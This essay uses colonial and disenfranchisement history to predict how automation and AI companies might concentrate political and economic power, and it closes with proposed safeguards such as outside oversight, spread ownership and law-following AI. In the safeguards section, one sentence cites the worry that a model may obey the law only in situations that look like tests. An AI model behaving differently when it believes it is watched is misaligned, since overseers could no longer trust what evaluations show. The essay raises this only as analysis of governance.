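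From 1853, men of any race could vote in the Cape Colony if they met a property or income test. When the Cape joined the Union of South Africa in 1910, the new constitution allowed parliament to remove this right only by a two-thirds majority of both houses sitting together. In 1930 parliament gave white women the vote but not other women, which nearly halved the share of the Cape's voters who were not white. In 1936 it took African voters off the common roll by the required two-thirds majority.

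In 1951 the National Party government passed a law to remove Coloured voters too. "Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed descent. The law passed with only an ordinary majority, and the highest court struck it down. The government then added judges to the court and enlarged the senate from 48 members to 89, and by 1956 it had succeeded. The National Party wanted Coloured voters removed because they tended to support its main rival and could decide close seats.

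These voters were a minority, while people without work would be most of the electorate in an automated democracy. Majorities are harder to exclude, but Mississippi did it. Black people were a majority there in 1890, when the state adopted a constitution with a poll tax and a literacy test. Two years later, fewer than one in ten black men of voting age were registered to vote. The federal government had withdrawn the last troops protecting black voters in the South in 1877, and Congress failed to pass a new law to protect them.

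White employers in both places badly needed black workers at the time. That need did not secure the workers' right to vote, so citizens who lose their jobs might not lose the vote for that reason alone. Voting rights were in danger when a governing party gained by excluding some voters and no outside body stopped it. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, thinks in *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* that existing democracies might keep serving their citizens for at least a while without an economic reason to, though he expects less redistribution. The Cape's history suggests they could do so for decades.

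Politicians could also keep holding elections while listening mainly to AI companies. Dalrymple writes that about 40 percent of members of the House of Commons owned East India Company shares. Much of Britain's public credit depended on the Company, so Parliament rescued it in 1773 and then let it ship its unsold tea directly to America. The tea undercut American merchants and helped provoke the revolution that cost Britain thirteen colonies. A government that drew most of its revenue from two or three AI companies would find it just as hard to let one fail or to tax it heavily.

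Voters can still obstruct data-centre construction. Dalrymple reports that local opposition in the United States blocked or delayed 75 major projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first three months of 2026.

If the Cape and Mississippi are a good guide, citizens of an automated democracy would keep their rights for as long as rival parties competed for the votes of people without jobs, and would lose them through a series of changes that each looked legal. This prediction would look too gloomy if a country relied mostly on AI revenue for twenty years, through several changes of government, and its citizens' benefits kept pace with its economy. Norway is an encouraging case, but it doesn't fully test the prediction because most Norwegians still work and pay tax.

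### Cheap generosity

Concentrated power might matter less if AI creates great wealth. In a half-joking essay, *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (2026), Alexander argues that most people would be fine even if a few AI owners captured everything. He points out that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged 10 percent of his wealth to charity. If Amodei came to own whole galaxies, Alexander suggests, even the worst-off person might receive a moon.

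Alexander calculates in *Open Thread 415* that if the economy grows 100-fold, redistributing 1 percent of wealth is enough to keep people with no savings as well off as they are now. If it grows a million-fold, 0.0001 percent is enough. He notes that Americans already redistribute about 2 percent of income through charity and 25 percent through government.

The arithmetic is right if land, food and energy do not become much more expensive. But the 25 percent is poor evidence of generosity, because many of the people who receive it can vote. Foreign aid is a better measure of what people give to those who can neither vote them out nor hurt them. In recent years it has been around 0.3 percent of rich countries' national income. At that rate, the recipients would get about 30 percent of today's average income after 100-fold growth, and would still be very rich after million-fold growth.

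Wealthy colonisers behaved inconsistently. Britain spent heavily to end slavery in its Caribbean colonies and to stop the slave trade. But when potato blight reached Ireland, then part of the United Kingdom, in 1845, about a million people died in the resulting famine. The government spent about £8 million on relief, much of which it originally intended as loans. That was less than half a percent of national income over the five years of the famine.

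Britain could easily have afforded more relief. Many ministers and officials thought it would make the Irish idle, and some saw the famine as a chance to replace small farms with larger ones. Meanwhile the Choctaw, whom the United States had driven out of Mississippi in the early 1830s, collected $170 for the Irish.

Britain became more generous to its colonies in the twentieth century, but only after strikes and riots spread through its Caribbean islands in the 1930s. Parliament passed a Colonial Development and Welfare Act in 1940, and in 1945 it promised £120 million over ten years. That was about 0.1 percent of Britain's national income, or four shillings per colonial subject, each year. In the same period the colonies had to hold growing reserves in London, so in effect they lent Britain far more than it gave them.

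Rich colonisers, then, gave large sums when they strongly believed people deserved help, and smaller sums when they worried about unrest. A ruler who relied on automation would have little unrest to fear, so much would depend on whom he thought deserving. If there were thousands of AI billionaires, some would surely be generous, and giving 0.0001 percent would take very little generosity. With a single ruler, everyone would depend on one person's opinions. A ruler with even a slight wish to humiliate people could also act on it without noticing the expense.

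### Countries with and without advanced AI

*The Invisible Charter*, a paper on AI and sovereignty, compares AI companies with the East India Company. It focuses on countries that cannot audit, copy or refuse the AI systems they depend on. The paper argues that AI companies could go from trading to governing, as the East India Company did, but much faster.

The comparison is useful but leaves out the wars. The Company took Bengal by force, with Indian soldiers and the help of Indian bankers. Indian rulers who only depended on the Company for a service usually lost less. The Nizam of Hyderabad relied on British troops and gave up control of his foreign relations, but his successors governed the state's internal affairs, under British supervision, until 1947. A country that rents its civil service from a foreign AI company seems more likely to end up like Hyderabad than like Bengal, unless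 the company also supplies its army.

Several AI owners might also check one another. Siam, now Thailand, stayed independent partly because Britain held Burma and France held Indochina, and each preferred a neutral country to a border with the other. Siam also made concessions to keep its independence. An 1855 treaty with Britain capped its import duties at 3 percent and exempted British subjects from its courts, and it later gave up large territories to both empires. In Africa, rivalry had the opposite effect. European governments rushed to claim land before their competitors could, and they agreed on rules for claiming it at the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. Rival AI powers could likewise protect a small country or hurry to control it, and the country might not know in advance which they would do.

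Thompson is more optimistic about rivalry, because a ruler must leave people enough to make staying worthwhile if they can move to a rival's territory. Between the world wars, many thousands of colonial subjects left French West Africa for the Gold Coast, where they could escape forced labour and earn more. This migration worried French officials, but it helped the migrants more than the people who stayed. France abolished forced labour in its colonies only in 1946, after Africans had won seats in the French parliament.

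Governments could change AI suppliers more easily than villagers could abandon their homes, particularly if they kept their own records in a form other systems could read. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, would give them another option. Some countries also have something scarce to offer. Stead and Hobbs report that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. This gives other countries a reason to protect Taiwan, but also a reason to want control of it, just as gold made others want the Cherokee's land.

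Most countries without advanced AI would probably keep their own governments but lose control over matters their AI suppliers cared about. Those with valuable minerals and only one possible supplier would be in the most danger. A few clear cases could count against this prediction. For example, a poor country might depend on a single AI company, repeatedly overrule it on taxes or data use, and keep both the service and the policy.

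### When AI replaces only office work

This scenario is the closest to conditions in late 2026. AI takes over much desk work, but people still build houses, pick fruit, care for patients and patrol the streets. Rulers would need far fewer clerks, while manual workers, soldiers and police would keep most of their leverage.

South Africa's gold mines needed manual labour for a century and were nearly always short of it. The mining companies recruited African workers jointly to avoid bidding against one another, and brought in men from as far away as Mozambique and Nyasaland. The law made it a crime for these men to leave before their contracts ended. The economist Francis Wilson calculated that African miners' real wages were no higher in 1969 than in 1911.

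In 1974 Malawi, formerly Nyasaland, stopped sending men to the mines, and Mozambique sent fewer after its independence the next year. The price of gold was also rising, and the companies raised wages steeply to attract South Africans. Black miners founded a legal union in 1982. Five years later about 300,000 of them went on strike for three weeks. The companies dismissed some 50,000 strikers and did not raise their pay offer, but by then the government and employers had to negotiate with organised black workers.

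Partial automation should therefore help manual workers where they can change jobs and form unions. Elsewhere, employers would have reason to ask the government for laws that keep workers in place. Even free workers might not gain much, because people who lost office jobs would compete with them. If a country had equal numbers of office and manual workers, and half the office workers looked for manual jobs, the number of people wanting manual jobs would rise by half.

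Evidence against this prediction would include manual workers' pay rising quickly in countries where they could not leave or organise, or stagnating for years where they were scarce and free to do both. Dismissed lawyers and officials would also be most dangerous to a government at this stage.

### Safeguards

Dalrymple thinks strong laws can tame today's technology companies as they eventually tamed the East India Company. 80,000 Hours proposes that AI companies disclose what their systems can do, and that lawmakers and auditors have access to the most powerful ones. The history supports this kind of outside oversight, provided that the overseer has its own information and does not depend on the company's money. Belgium's parliament acted on the Congo after years of reports from sources outside Leopold's control. Britain's Parliament, where many members owned East India Company shares, took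 85 years to bring the Company under full control.

However, outside control does not always spread power. Dalrymple's other example of a state controlling its companies is China, where regulators stopped the $310 billion flotation of Ant Group in 2020, days after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them. That moved power from a businessman to Xi Jinping. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that more government oversight of AI could make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for officials to do so.

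The computer scientist Boaz Barak argues in *All Watched Over* that no company, government or AI should have a monopoly on intelligence. He credits America's success to its checks and balances, noting that not all its presidents were saints or geniuses. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. Alexander points out that ordinary people can already buy shares in some AI companies, and that $25,000 in the stock market would become $2.5 million after 100-fold growth.

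Shares are worth something only as long as the powerful respect property. In *Dos Capital*, an essay that collects several writers' doubts that they will, Oliver Habryka says that property rights have not historically survived changes of this size. Native Americans, for example, lost much of the land that treaties had guaranteed them. People may also sell what they own. *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality* criticises a scenario in which everyone receives a claim to resources in space and the wealthy buy most of the claims. It argues that whoever designs the claims can choose whether to let people sell them.

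The United States tried spreading ownership in 1887, when Congress began dividing tribal land into family plots. Native Americans held about 138 million acres that year and 48 million in 1934. The government sold much of the lost land as surplus, and many families sold their plots or lost them over unpaid taxes. Land that owners could not sell was safer, but the government managed it for them and kept such poor accounts of their money that it agreed to a $3.4 billion settlement in 2009. A ban on selling AI shares would protect people only if they could also sue or replace whoever held the shares for them.

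Dalrymple warns that the time for undoing corporate power runs out quickly. The Gurindji in Australia and the native communities of Michigan secured land while they still had some leverage. The Cape's voters had a written guarantee instead, which the government got around. People bargaining now would probably do better to ask for something they can use in a later dispute, such as part-ownership of a data centre or control over its electricity supply, than for a promise of future payments. American towns that can refuse a data centre are in a good position to ask for that kind of ownership or control.

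Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even when obeying would benefit their owners. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, finds this legally practical. For example, Spanish investment funds are not legal persons, but they need a regulator's approval to operate and can pay fines from their own assets. An AI agent could work the same way, with a new review whenever its developer retrained it. Hernandez Delgado is less confident that the proposal is technically feasible, because a model may learn to obey the law only in situations that look like tests.

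Many colonial abuses were legal, which is another difficulty for law-following AI. Such an AI might have enforced the Congo's 40-hour limit on forced labour, but it would also have sent men to the mines at Potosí and kept Africans from buying land in South Africa, because the law required both.

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. Anthropic asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that people seizing power have needed in the past, and to refuse to help them even if the request comes from Anthropic. It also says that laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, and that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law.

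An article in Lawfare objects that a real constitution limits a ruler to protect the ruled, which Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not set out to do. Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in effect, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, that it is too early to make the document hard to amend, because people are still learning what it should contain. That is reasonable for a chatbot but much less so for an AI that runs a tax office or an army. The East India Company's directors also sent their officials sensible instructions, but Parliament could not judge whether anyone followed them until the act of 1773 let ministers read the letters that came back from India. A similar rule for AI would let outsiders inspect how a developer trains any model that a government uses to collect taxes or carry weapons, and would require their approval for any changes.
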